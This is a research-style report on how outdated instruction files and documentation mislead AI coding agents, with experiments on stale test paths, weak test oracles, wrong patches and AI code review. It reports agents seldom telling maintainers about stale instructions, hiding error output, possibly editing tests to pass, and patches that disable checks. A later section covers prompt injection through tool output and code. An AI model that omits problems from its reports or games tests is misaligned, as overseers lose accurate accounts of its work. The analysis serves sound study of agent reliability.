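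| 3 | Runs `pytest tests/ifds` and pipes the output through `tail` | The folder is missing and no tests ran | No |
| 4 | Searches the repository for the tests | `tests/analysis/ifds` | No |
| 5 | Runs the tests in that folder | The tests pass | No |

Call 3 should count as a failure. When a program ends, it returns a number called an exit status, which is zero for success. According to pytest's *Exit codes*, the testing tool returns 4 for a command-line mistake and 5 when it collects no tests, and either number would indicate a problem.

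The agents hid that number by piping the output through `tail` or `head`, which print only the last or first few lines. They probably did this to shorten the test output. According to GNU's *Pipelines*, a page of the Bash shell manual, commands connected this way return the exit status of the last one unless the `pipefail` option is on. Since `tail` had run without error, the shell reported success.

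In 64 of the 80 runs with the stale command, at least one call on the old path ran no tests, and Claude Code flagged none of these calls as an error. In all 40 Sonnet runs, the output still showed that the folder was missing and that no tests had run, so Sonnet could still notice. In 16 of the 38 Haiku runs that used the old path, Haiku discarded this message by sending error messages to `/dev/null`.

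The first check of the fix tested nothing in 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command and in none of its 40 runs with the corrected command. An agent that stopped after such a check would have delivered an untested fix, and a tool that counts every test command as a check would have recorded the fix as verified. Sonnet went on to run the real tests every time. Haiku did not in two of its 38 runs, but only one Haiku run with the stale command left its bug in place, so at least one of those two still fixed the bug.

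Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, describe a less visible failure with a worse result. An agent running GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository. At its second step, it ran a command that was supposed to enter the repository. The command printed nothing and left the agent where it was, but the agent assumed it had worked and built the whole site in the wrong folder. The first error appeared at step 23, when Git reported that the folder was not a repository. The case shows how an agent can continue on a false assumption when no output contradicts it, although no outdated document was involved.

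An error message helps only if it changes what the agent does. Zhao and colleagues examined 610 successful and 1,184 failed runs by seven models, most of which are now old. Visible error signals appeared about equally often in both groups (74% and 72%), but 92% of the successful runs responded to at least one signal before recovery became impossible, compared with 37% of the failed runs. The method may account for part of this gap, because in the median failed run only one step separated the decisive error from the point after which the agent never recovered, which left little time to respond.

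### What the detour cost

Sonnet used 7.8 tool calls per run with the stale test command and 5.8 with the correct one. The two extra calls fit the sequence above, in which the stale command added a failed test run and a search.

| Average tool calls per run | Stale | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, test command | 7.8 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| Haiku, test command | 16.0 | 18.2 | 14.0 |
| Sonnet, procedure | 7.9 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
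| Haiku, procedure | 12.4 | 11.2 | 10.5 |

These averages use the median run for each task. Only the difference for Sonnet on the test command was distinguishable from chance, and that result is exploratory and not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The stale version took more calls in seven of the eight tasks. If the line made no difference, at least seven of eight tasks would point in the same direction about one time in 14.

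Haiku appears to have done better with the stale command than with the correct one, but its runs varied too much to support that conclusion. Depending on the task, it used from 18 fewer calls to 9 more with the stale command. It followed the stale command about as often as Sonnet did, so the lack of a measurable increase in calls doesn't mean that it ignored the command.

In aghub, the number of extra calls caused by the stale line depended on how specific the bug report was. With a broad report, the line added about two calls for each model. When the report named the function, the line added almost none, even for Sonnet, which still entered the old folder in most of those runs. An agent that has the function's name can apparently leave a wrong folder quickly.

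None of this was visible in the finished code. In four of the eight pyflow tasks, all 15 Sonnet runs produced exactly the same patch, whether the line was stale, correct or missing.

But the tasks were easy, which limits what the success rate can show. The agents fixed nearly every bug under all conditions, so there was little chance of seeing a stale line cause a failure. The researchers also accepted a bug only if the project's tests could detect it, so an agent that found the right tests could always check its work. Harder tasks or weaker tests might lead to failures instead of detours. Both models come from Anthropic and ran in Claude Code, so agents from other vendors may behave differently.

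### Recovery without repair

After using an outdated path, the agents reached the right tests or folder in 130 of 133 runs. They searched the repository first in 98 of these runs and went there directly in the other 32. The median recovery took two calls.

Agents seldom reported the stale instruction to the people who could have corrected it. Of the 133 final replies, 21 mentioned the outdated path or layout, and none recommended correcting the instruction. No agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs.

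Whether Sonnet mentioned the missing test folder seems to have depended on when it ran the command. When the bug report named the function, Sonnet usually ran the command to check its fix, and it mentioned the missing folder in 17 of 20 replies. When the report was broad, Sonnet ran the command at the start to reproduce the bug, and it mentioned the folder in none of 20. Perhaps the agent's final reply describes how it checked its work but leaves out problems it solved along the way. The study can't confirm this, because the two kinds of report were for different bugs.

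Claude Code reported conflicts much more often in Xu and Wu's experiment, where it also ran Sonnet 5.5 and mentioned the conflict in nearly every reply. That conflict affected how the delivered code looked, while a moved test folder affects only how the agent gets to the result. An agent may treat the first as worth reporting and the second as a minor obstacle.

Some agents noticed outdated text and deliberately left it alone. In 22 of its 120 aghub runs, Haiku pointed out other outdated parts of the instruction file in its final reply, often explaining that they were not part of the bug. This restraint is reasonable, because the user had asked for a bug fix and an agent that changes more than the task requires can do damage, as Codex CLI did when it rewrote working code to match an outdated file. But the next session will load the same outdated text.

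### Principal and interest

Technical debt is work that a software team has put off and that makes later work harder. The principal is the effort of doing the postponed work, and the interest is the extra effort that everyone spends until then. An outdated instruction is documentation debt. In pyflow, the principal is a one-line edit that changes `tests/ifds` to `tests/analysis/ifds`. For Sonnet, the interest is about two tool calls each time a session uses the command.

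Whoever pays for the agent's tokens bears the cost of each detour, but a maintainer has to correct the stale instruction. When the agent recovers and delivers a working patch, the maintainer may not learn of the problem, because the only trace of the detour is often a transcript that nobody reads. If the agent failed to fix the bug, someone would look into the reason and might find the outdated line.

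The total interest over a period is roughly

sessions × share of sessions that use the line × extra cost per use.

Suppose a project has 300 agent sessions a month and 10% of them use the outdated command. At two extra calls each, the line adds 60 calls a month. That is a small amount of extra work, but correcting the line takes about a minute. The cog line added no measurable work because no task used it. Mehtiyev and colleagues measured only the extra work per use, not how often ordinary tasks reach such lines. They expect outdated lines to add the most work when they describe steps that most tasks share, and suggest that maintainers with little time check the test commands first. Three cases can't establish that pattern as a general rule, though it follows from the arithmetic if each use adds a similar amount of work.

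### Correct the line or delete it?

Correcting the line worked better than deleting it. With a corrected line, no agent used an outdated path. Deleting it worked nearly as well for the test command, but in aghub the agents still went to the old folder in 20 of 80 runs.

All 20 of those runs had a broad bug report. No file mentioned the old folder any more, so the agents had guessed it from the structure of the code. An old path was usually a sensible choice once, and an agent without guidance may choose it too. When the report named the function, deletion worked in every run.

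Deleting the stale line about the test command also didn't save Sonnet any effort. It used 7.8 calls per run with or without the line, presumably because without it Sonnet had to find the tests itself. Deletion didn't restore the help that the correct line had given.

The ranking was the same for written coding standards in the experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues, where a wrong standard was worse than none. The case for deleting a line is stronger for a convention than for a path, because agents in that study never recovered from a wrong standard, while agents with a wrong path nearly always did. Neither study measured how much work it takes a maintainer to correct a line. The new location of a moved folder is usually in the version history, but correcting a rounding rule may require asking the finance team.

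### Instructions that fail without an error

The agents recovered because the outdated paths no longer existed. Even if the shell reports success when an agent looks for a missing folder, the output is usually strange enough to prompt a search. The missing folder was easier to notice in aghub than in pyflow because Claude Code flagged it as an error in 20 of the 24 Haiku runs and 13 of the 31 Sonnet runs that used the old path.

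If the old path still exists, the agent doesn't get this signal. If the pyflow developers had copied the tests to the new folder and left the old ones behind, the outdated command would have run the old tests, which might have passed. In Vasilopoulos's game, an outdated specification similarly led an agent to deprecated code that was still in the project.

An agent that follows a wrong business rule gets no sign of its mistake. In the payment example, an instruction file contains the line "Always round fees up", and the agent writes a function that does this. Every file it needs exists and every command runs. For a payment of $1.70, the function returns 5 cents instead of 4, and 5 cents is a plausible fee. To notice the mistake, the agent would need the specification or a test based on it.

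*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) shows the same problem with another business value in a small demonstration. An agent working on a shop's code read that orders of 100 or more qualified for free shipping. Someone then lowered the threshold to 50 in the configuration file without the agent seeing the change. When asked about an order of 60, the agent said it did not qualify. The agent had relied on its own earlier tool output rather than outdated documentation, but its wrong answer was just as plausible.

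Zhao and colleagues measured how hard it is to recognise such failures from the agent's behaviour. They gave another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the beginning of a run and asked it to judge whether the agent had already passed the point of no return. When the model knew only the task's name, it caught 38% of failures caused by the environment, but only 3% of those in which the agent had ignored a stated requirement. When it also knew the task's main requirements, it caught 42% and 22%. Knowing the requirements helped most with the second kind of failure, which resembles a wrong fee, but the model still missed most of those.

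*Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes how such errors are usually found. The patch follows the prompt, matches the code's style and passes the tests, but a domain expert then recognises that it breaks a rule nobody had written into the repository.

Later work builds on an uncorrected mistake. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents series of 20 requests without feedback. Each request started from the code that the previous one had left. After a mistake, the next request failed about twice as often as it did on clean code. This was partly because the requests after a mistake were harder, but the same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when the agent started from the developers' correct code.

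In the same experiment, agents that received no signal of failure repaired 8 to 30% of newly failing tests during the next request, depending on the model. When they received a message saying only that verification had failed, and a chance to repair their work, they repaired 28 to 60%. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents develop features in stages, agents never noticed an earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. These mistakes did not necessarily come from outdated text. An agent that has followed an outdated instruction is in a similar position, with the added difficulty that rereading its instructions to check its work would confirm the error.

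The damage from a stale rounding rule is also harder to undo than the damage from a stale test path. Once a maintainer corrects the test path, the next agent runs the right tests. Correcting the rounding rule only protects new code. Functions that agents wrote under the old rule will keep charging the wrong fee until someone finds and changes them.

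## Why do tests and code review miss the error?

Tests and code review often miss errors that come from outdated text because they rely on the same text. A test compares the code's output with an expected value, so the wrong code passes if that value came from the same outdated wiki page as the code. A reviewer compares the change with what they remember or can look up, which may come from that page too. Tests and review can catch the error when the expected value or the reviewer's knowledge comes from a different source.

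### Where the expected value comes from

A test oracle is whatever determines whether a test's result is correct, usually an expected value written into the test. This value has to come from someone who knows what the program should do, because running the program shows only what it does.

In the payment example, suppose an agent followed the version 2 wiki page and wrote a fee function that rounds exact half cents up, although the specification requires rounding them to the even cent. A developer tests the function with payments of $10, $20, $50 and $100 and takes the expected fees from the specification (25 cents, 50 cents, $1.25 and $2.50). All four tests pass because a fee of 2.5% on an even number of dollars is always a whole number of cents, so the tests never require rounding. They would pass even if the agent had taken the chat message literally and rounded every fraction up.

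The wiki rule is wrong for only 1 in 80 amounts, all of them multiples of 20 cents, so tests with realistic prices such as $4.99 or $19.95 never expose the error. Payments of $1.00, $5.00 and $25.00 do expose it. For $1.00, the function returns 3 cents, but the specification requires 2.

If the developer instead picks *n* amounts at random and checks each fee against the specification, the chance of exposing the error is

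1 − (79/80)^*n*.

With twenty amounts the chance is about 22%, and it takes 239 to reach 95%. A developer who has read the rounding clause needs only one, because the clause mentions exact halves and the developer therefore knows which amounts to try.

Adding tests doesn't help if their expected values come from the wiki or from the code itself. The table shows what happens to a test for a $1.00 payment.

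| Source of the expected fee | Expected fee | Wrong code (returns 3 cents) | Corrected code (returns 2 cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification, version 3 | 2 cents | Fails | Passes |
| Wiki page, version 2 | 3 cents | Passes | Fails |
| Output of the wrong code | 3 cents | Passes | Fails |

A test with the wrong expected value also makes the error harder to fix. When a developer corrects the function, the test fails, and someone has to work out whether the code or the test is wrong. An agent told to make all tests pass might restore the old rule.

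The usual measures of test quality don't reveal this problem. Code coverage is the share of the code that the tests run, and a single payment may run the whole fee function. The mutation score is the share of small, deliberate faults that the tests detect. The wiki-based test for $1.00 would improve this score because it fails when someone changes the function to round halves to the even cent, even though that change corrects the function. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) reports only weak correlations between these scores and bug detection when models generate the tests from buggy code.

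### Tests that a model writes

Coding agents often write both the code and its tests, and the code is then the easiest place to find expected values. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) covers 20 methods that use a language model to generate test oracles. Of these, 75% gave the model the program under test, 30% gave it a specification and 20% gave it documentation. Some methods used more than one of these.

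Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how well tests detect faults when models write them after faulty code. They had five models write solutions to small programming tasks and kept the wrong solutions that failed no more than half of the task's reference tests, so the faults were fairly hard to catch. Models then wrote tests for these solutions. Tests based on the task description alone detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code. Prompting the model to reason step by step made no apparent difference.

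The researchers think the faulty code becomes part of the context and influences what the model writes next. That can't be the only problem, since tests written without the code still missed three quarters of the faults. The model may misread the task in the same way when writing the code and the tests, or the tests may not include an input that triggers the fault.

Real bugs have a similar effect. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 models write tests from buggy and fixed versions of 318 Java methods. The buggy versions led to more tests that required the wrong behaviour and fewer that exposed it. For example, one method should treat two pieces of text as equal if they contain the same characters, even when Java stores them as different types of object. The buggy version didn't, and a model wrote a test that required the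 two to be unequal.

Replacing the code in the prompt with a model-written description of the method's purpose reduced the problem, but adding the description while leaving the buggy code in place was not enough. This approach works only if the model can infer the purpose from the method's name and surroundings. It often can for a text comparison, but it can't tell from a fee function's name which way to round exact halves.

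Tests that require the wrong behaviour can also last a long time. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) took 145 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They added small faults that the projects' own tests didn't detect, then had a model write tests for the changed code. Depending on the project, 8 to 17% of these tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4 to 4.8% did the opposite and so revealed the fault.

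Many existing tools would have discarded even those few useful tests, because they keep only tests that pass on the code they are given. After several later commits to the projects, 83 to 91% of the harmful tests still passed only on the faulty code.

Charoosaei and colleagues used artificial faults and assumed that developers accept generated tests without checking them. A developer who did check might catch many of these faults. An error from a wiki page would be harder to catch, because a developer who checks the test against the page will find that the two agree.

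Giving the model the specification helps only to a limited extent. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), model-written tests detected at most about 30% of faults, even when the model had an explicit description of the intended behaviour and inputs that triggered the fault. The study excluded easy faults, so the rate for ordinary ones may be higher. The rounding clause is also simpler than many requirements, because calculating the expected fee takes only one multiplication and one rounding step.

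None of these experiments gave the model an outdated document. In the payment example, the agent would have both the wiki page and its own code in context when it writes the tests, and the two would agree. The tests would then probably repeat the error at least as often as tests based on faulty code alone, but this is an inference.

### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

Weak tests are common in well-run projects too. The best evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from open-source Python projects. An agent gets an issue's description and has to write a patch, which counts as correct if it passes the project developers' tests.

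Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined three agents' patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. When the researchers ran all of the project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then used a model to write tests that would pass on either the agent's patch or the developers' fix, but not both, and found that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the fix.

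A patch that behaves differently may still be correct, since an issue can allow several solutions. The researchers inspected 77 such patches and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. From this, they estimate that 11% of all passing patches are wrong. One incorrect patch was for a mathematics library that reported imaginary coordinates when there were none. The patch turned off the check in the mode where this happened, so the library also accepted coordinates that were in fact imaginary.

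A later study, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), found more failures by having models write extra tests for the same benchmark, including tests aimed at patches that look right but aren't. These tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches (19.78%) from 30 leading agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

In one example, the web framework Django had to pass a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test used the password `secret`, which is already text and needs no conversion, so 25 patches that didn't convert other kinds of value passed the test.

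The 19.78% figure may be too high, because the extra tests are based on the developers' fix and can require details that the issue never mentions. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined 55 Django patches that passed the benchmark's tests but that they classed as wrong, nearly all because the patches failed the stronger tests. A model judged that the issue clearly required the tested behaviour in only 6 cases, did not require it in 32, and was unclear in 14. No person checked these judgments, but if they are roughly right and other projects are similar, the true share of wrong patches is well below one in five.

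These agents are also no longer the strongest, and nothing suggests that outdated documents caused their errors. The studies are still relevant because the tests came from developers who had just fixed the issue and knew what the code should do. A team has less protection if its tests come from an agent that read the wrong page. In the experiment by Xu and Wu, for example, Claude Code passed every test while mostly following an outdated instruction file.

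### Working code from an informal source

An older experiment with human programmers shows how an informal source can lead programmers to write code that works but is wrong in a way ordinary tests don't check. *You Get Where You're Looking for* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2016) compared Stack Overflow with other sources of information. According to a magazine article about the study (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017), the 54 participants, mostly students, each had four short programming tasks for an Android app. One group could use only Stack Overflow, another only the official Android documentation, a third only two books, and a fourth any source. The instructions didn't mention security, but every task had both secure and insecure solutions.

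| Source | Tasks with working code | Working and secure | Working but insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 67% | 18 | 17 |
| Books | 66% | 27 | 10 |
| Official documentation | 40% | 18 | 3 |

Participants who used Stack Overflow got more code to work than those who used the official documentation, but only about half of their working code was secure, compared with 86% in the documentation group. The two groups were about the same size, and each produced 18 solutions that both worked and were secure, so nearly all of the Stack Overflow group's additional working code was insecure. A test that checked only whether the app worked would have passed all 17 of that group's insecure solutions.

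The official documentation thus led to fewer insecure solutions but more unfinished tasks, which are at least easy to notice. It didn't increase the total number of secure solutions.

Participants sometimes recognised the problem but used the code anyway, including one who said "I know this is a very bad idea". Many had little chance to recognise it. Of the 20 relevant Stack Overflow threads with ready-to-use code, 10 contained only insecure code, and only 3 of those 10 discussed the security implications. Participants who could use any source visited the official documentation more often than Stack Overflow, but as time ran out they often pasted code from Stack Overflow. Their results resembled those of the group limited to Stack Overflow.

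The comparison with coding agents is loose because the participants were people working under time pressure, and the advice was insecure rather than outdated. The experiment also restricted what participants could read, whereas an agent usually receives official and informal text together.

### What the reviewer doesn't see

Code review can also miss an error that tests missed, because a reviewer usually sees only the result of the agent's work. In the payment example, the change might contain a line with `ROUND_HALF_UP`, a standard option in Python's library for decimal numbers. The code is short and tidy, and most people learn to round halves up at school, so nothing in the line suggests that it breaks a rule.

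A change shows only the files that the agent edited, so it includes neither the wiki page that the agent read nor the rounding clause in the specification. Agents also seldom name their source, as Mehtiyev and colleagues found. A reviewer who doubts the rounding may search for the rule and find the same wiki page. The code, its test and the page then all match, which looks like strong confirmation even though all three have one origin.

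Giving a reviewer more evidence doesn't necessarily solve this. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) describes a small model that reviewed a faulty Django patch. The patch was meant to accept only true and false, but it also accepted the number 1, which Python treats as equal to true. The model accepted the patch in all five votes when it saw only the issue and the code change. When it was also given additional evidence, including a note that no tests had run and a hint about the values 0 and 1, it rejected the patch in all five. However, with evidence in this form, the model also rejected 75.5% of acceptable patches, so it had probably become stricter without getting much better at telling good patches from bad ones.

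A change's description can also influence the reviewer's verdict. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026), which is mainly about deliberate manipulation, found that the framing of a description can lead AI reviewers to miss known vulnerabilities, and that hiding the description let them catch the ones they had missed. An honest description might have a similar effect. If an agent writes "rounds fees as described in the payments wiki", a reviewer may take the rule as settled. But that sentence also reveals the source, so hiding it would remove the best clue that the rule is out of date.

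### How well do AI reviewers catch wrong patches?

Many teams now have a second model review each change. Shen and colleagues tested three Claude models as reviewers on 90 Django patches that agents had written, 55 of them wrong and 35 correct. The reviewers had the issue text and the full code. They could run commands and write their own tests, but had no access to the internet, the official fix or the stronger tests. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before it answers.

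| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort | Correct patches rejected, low effort | Correct patches rejected, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 of 55 | 25 of 55 | 2 of 35 | 2 of 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36 of 55 | 27 of 55 | 2 of 35 | 3 of 35 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43 of 55 | 28 of 55 | 2 of 35 | 4 of 35 |

More effort helped every model, though for Sonnet the difference was not statistically clear. Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. If one in six incoming patches is wrong, Opus at high effort would raise the share of correct patches from 83.3% of those submitted to 91.2% of those accepted, at a cost of about 12 cents a review. About one in eleven accepted patches would still be wrong.

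Two of the three authors work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that uses a model to review code changes, though the result doesn't make such tools look especially good. The authors also corrected 11 of the 90 labels after collecting the reviews, but the main conclusions were the same with the original labels.

This result is open to the same doubt about whether the issues required what the stronger tests check. Of the 55 wrong patches, 32 may be wrong only by a standard that the reviewer never received, and the other 23 are too few to show that more effort helps. It may be unfair to blame the reviewer for accepting those 32, but they resemble the fee error quite closely. The rounding clause is also a requirement that appears in neither the task nor the code, so a reviewer that judges the change by what it has been given will probably accept it.

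Asking the same model again is unlikely to help. Repeating 20 of the Opus reviews at high effort changed none of the verdicts. Two reviewers that each accept 45% of wrong patches would both accept about 20% of them (0.45 × 0.45) if their mistakes were independent, but still 45% if they made the same mistakes.

An AI reviewer from another company might make different mistakes. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested this in small experiments, each using five Python functions with one planted bug apiece. When the correct behaviour depended on specialist knowledge, the share of AI reviews that found the bug ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on how obscure the rule was. One function used the wrong method to estimate rates between known values. All five reviews by Claude criticised an assumption about sorting instead and declared the function correct.

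The paper then used four models from three families and again found rates from 0 to 100%, depending on both the model and the rule. Reviewing with a different model can therefore help with rules that some models know. But a rule that exists only in one company's private specification isn't in any model's training data, so whichever model reviews the code needs to be given the relevant clause.

A reviewer may also use the same documents as the code's author. If an instruction file contains the incorrect rule "Always round fees up", an AI reviewer that loads the file starts with the same rule and may even reject code that rounds correctly. Shen and colleagues ran their reviewers in a clean configuration, so their figures don't include this effect. Agents mostly follow such files when they write code, and there is no obvious reason they would stop when they review it.

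### Do people check more carefully?

Developers say they distrust AI-written code, but many don't always check it. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% didn't trust AI-written code to be functionally correct, but only 48% always checked it before committing. The survey comes from Sonar, which sells a code-scanning tool and so has an interest in showing that developers check too little.

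In the academic survey *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), most of the 239 practitioners also reported lower initial trust in pull requests written by AI. When deciding whether to approve one, they considered their own independent reasoning more important than tests or explanations, and they valued information about where the code came from. Reviewers who did this in practice would have a fair chance of finding the wiki page behind the fee function, but the survey recorded only what people said they would do.

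*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they were to accept a change without further explanation once it had passed all automated checks. The gap between AI-written and human-written changes was largest for refactoring, which restructures code and should not change its behaviour. For these changes, 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI-written version and 21 were more willing. For added tests, the gap was much smaller, at 81 to 39. Reviewers may be wrong to be less wary of AI-written tests, given how often model-written tests confirm faulty code.

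The researchers treat these gaps as upper limits, partly because the question about AI always came second. Respondents with more experience of code review weren't noticeably more or less sceptical.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study of actual reviews, found that more than 95% of AI comments were about improving the code or finding defects. Human reviewers made such comments too, but they also tried to understand the change, discussed testing and shared knowledge. Developers adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI agents.

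Adoption doesn't measure accuracy, because developers may ignore good suggestions or accept bad ones from a colleague. The difference in subject matter is probably more important for outdated rules, because a question such as "Why do we round halves up here?" can lead to the wiki page and then to the specification, while a suggestion to simplify the function can't.

None of these studies measured how often human reviewers catch a wrong business rule, so it is unclear whether humans do better than the AI reviewers that accepted about half of the wrong patches.

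### When someone does catch it

A reviewer who knows the project's history can recognise an outdated rule without looking anything up, as Vasilopoulos could with his game. In the payment example, the person who wrote version 3 of the specification would probably notice `ROUND_HALF_UP` straight away.

This works only if that person reviews the change and has time to read it. Agents make this less likely by producing more code than a few experts can read. Shen and colleagues cite one developer who produced as many pull requests in three days with an agent as in three years without one.

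Existing tests can catch the error if they are based on the correct rule and the agent hasn't changed them. In Xu and Wu's experiment, for example, the original tests exposed most of Codex CLI's rewrites of working code. They would not have caught the error in a new function that followed the outdated file, because no test for that function existed yet.

Another check is a contract test, which tests whether one program's output meets the requirements of a program that relies on it. If the company's ledger team has a test that expects a fee of 2 cents for a $1.00 payment, the new function will fail it before release. This works only if the ledger team took the expected value from the specification and chose an amount for which the rules differ. If both teams worked from the wiki, both systems will use the wrong fee and the test will pass.

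Errors that pass all these checks may still show up in production. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey of 300 engineering leaders, 81% of whom said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. They also reported that 35% of AI-written code reached production before their teams fully understood it. The survey comes from Undo, which sells debugging software, and it doesn't separate errors caused by outdated text from other errors.

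A wrong fee is easier to overlook than an outage. Suppose the company processes a million payments a month, spread evenly over all whole-cent amounts, with an average of $50. Under the specification, it would collect about $1.25 million in fees. The wiki rule overcharges 12,500 customers by one cent each, a total of $125, or 0.01% of the fees. Rounding every fraction up overcharges 487,500 customers and adds $4,875, or 0.39%. An alarm on total fee income would almost certainly miss the first error and might well miss the second.

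Comparing each fee with a separate calculation would reveal either error on the first day. The wiki rule alone would produce hundreds of mismatches. The separate calculation has to follow the specification, because if another agent wrote it after reading the same wiki page, the two sets of fees would match.

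## What reduces the risk, and what does each remedy cost?

Correcting an outdated line has the best evidence, but somebody has to notice the line and know the right answer. Adding a sentence that gives existing code precedence also worked well, though researchers tested it only where the code was right. Automatic checks find missing names and paths with little effort but miss wrong business rules. For a rule such as how to round a fee, a test based on the specification is probably the best protection, because it can expose the error whichever document misled the agent.

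| Remedy | Measured with coding agents? | Main cost | Would it catch the old rounding rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving existing code precedence | Yes, where the code was right | Wrong new code where the existing code is outdated | Only if existing functions follow version 3 |
| Correcting or deleting lines | Yes, for paths and coding standards | Finding the line and the right answer | Yes, once someone notices it |
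| Automatic checks | Mostly for how much they detect | Reviewing false alarms | Only if they compare the page with the specification |
| Checking saved notes against the code | Partly, by a vendor | Extra file reads | Only if the code is right |
| Owner, version and expiry labels | Little direct evidence | Regular reviews | Only if the agent sees the label and acts on it |
| Tests based on the specification | Not against outdated text | Writing and updating the tests | Yes |

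### Giving existing code precedence

The sentence that Xu and Wu tested takes almost no effort to use, because a user adds it once to a personal instruction file and it then applies to all of that user's projects. Agents given the sentence mostly followed the code, and nobody had to find the outdated line first.

In their test the documentation was always the outdated source, but during a migration the code usually is. Suppose a team decides to replace `print()` with logging, updates AGENTS.md and starts converting 30 modules. Until the team has converted most of them, an agent that follows the existing code will keep adding `print()`. The same problem arises when a requirement changes. If the company has just adopted version 3 of the payment specification but its functions still round exact halves up, the agent will write the next function the old way.

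In some of Mohammadi and colleagues' trials, agents wrote good code because they followed a written standard instead of worse existing code. An instruction to follow existing code over documentation would have turned most of those good decisions into bad ones if it had worked as well as Xu and Wu's precedence sentence.

If all mistakes are equally harmful, the document must be wrong in more than half of its conflicts with the code before always following the code is better than always following the document. That share probably varies a lot between projects. Xu and Wu suggest that makers of agent software put a rule to follow the code in the system prompt, where it would reach every user. That includes teams in the middle of a migration and teams that treat their documentation as binding. Because the system prompt outranks project files, those teams might struggle to override the rule. A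 team that sets the rule itself can account for how its code is changing.

### Commands, descriptions and requirements

A more careful rule would treat each line according to its purpose. Xu and Wu distinguish rules for the agent from descriptions of the code, and propose training models to check the descriptions. Binding requirements need separate treatment, because code that breaks one is wrong even if every module breaks it.

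| Kind of text | Example | What to do if the code differs |
|---|---|---|
| Command to the agent | "Run the tests before you commit" | Follow the command |
| Description of the code | "The IFDS tests are in `tests/ifds`" | Follow the code and report the outdated line |
| Binding requirement | "Round exact halves to the even cent" (specification, version 3) | Follow the requirement in new code and report existing code that breaks it |

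When existing code doesn't meet a requirement, the agent should report it instead of rewriting it, because changing live fee functions may affect other systems and past invoices. The user can then decide whether to fix the functions.

The wording of a line often doesn't show whether it describes older code or records a decision about all new code. "Use `print()` for progress messages" could mean either. An agent can't tell which, so the person who writes the line has to make it clear. During a migration, a line such as "New code uses logging; modules we haven't converted still use `print()`" explains why old and new code differ.

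Most of the work is sorting old lines, because someone has to find out whether the team still endorses each one. The three-way rule is a proposal, and Xu and Wu's results don't show how reliably agents would apply it.

### Precedence and prompt injection

Models give tool output low priority to protect users from injected commands. A model maker could try to solve the problem of stale instructions by raising that priority, so that code the model reads counts as much as an instruction file. But a command hidden in a downloaded package or web page also reaches the model as tool output, so it would gain the same weight. The change would therefore weaken the protection that OpenAI's instruction-hierarchy training provides.

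Xu and Wu's sentence is narrower. Tool output keeps its low rank, and the user's instruction permits the agent to copy only the existing code's conventions from it. This fits existing training, which lets models use tool output as information.

Even this narrow permission could help an attacker who can add code to the repository. If several modules in a copied library turn off certificate checks, an agent that follows existing conventions may turn them off in a new module too. The code contains no command, so a filter for injected instructions would have nothing to detect. The related attack in *XOXO* altered code without changing the code's behavior.

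Xu and Wu do not report testing their sentence under attack. A cautious team could limit the sentence to code that its own developers have reviewed, exclude third-party folders, and give security rules priority over any convention in the code. However, each exception makes the sentence longer and adds another distinction that the agent has to get right.

### Correcting, deleting or shortening a file

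Mohammadi and colleagues found that an outdated standard was worse than none, and Mehtiyev and colleagues found that correcting a line worked better than deleting it. These findings are compatible because deleting a wrong line can help even if correcting it helps more.

A maintainer who knows the right answer should correct the outdated line, while one who knows only that the line is wrong can delete it or replace it with a link to the specification. The link requires an extra lookup by the agent, but it can't contain an outdated rounding rule, and a script can find it if it breaks.

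Vasilopoulos reports that maintaining about 26,000 lines of material for agents took one part-time developer roughly one or two hours a week. Updating a document in the same session as the code took about five minutes, and he spent 30 to 45 minutes every two weeks reviewing all the documents. Outdated documents still misled agents at least twice.

Whether this work is justified depends on how much instruction files help. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on real Python tasks, including 138 from 12 projects whose developers had written an instruction file and 300 benchmark tasks from projects without one. Agents worked with no file, a model-generated file or, in the 12 projects, the developers' own file.

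| File and tasks | Success rate, compared with no file | Average cost, compared with no file |
|---|---|---|
| Generated file, 300 benchmark tasks | 0.5% lower | 20% higher |
| Generated file, 138 project tasks | 2% lower | 23% higher |
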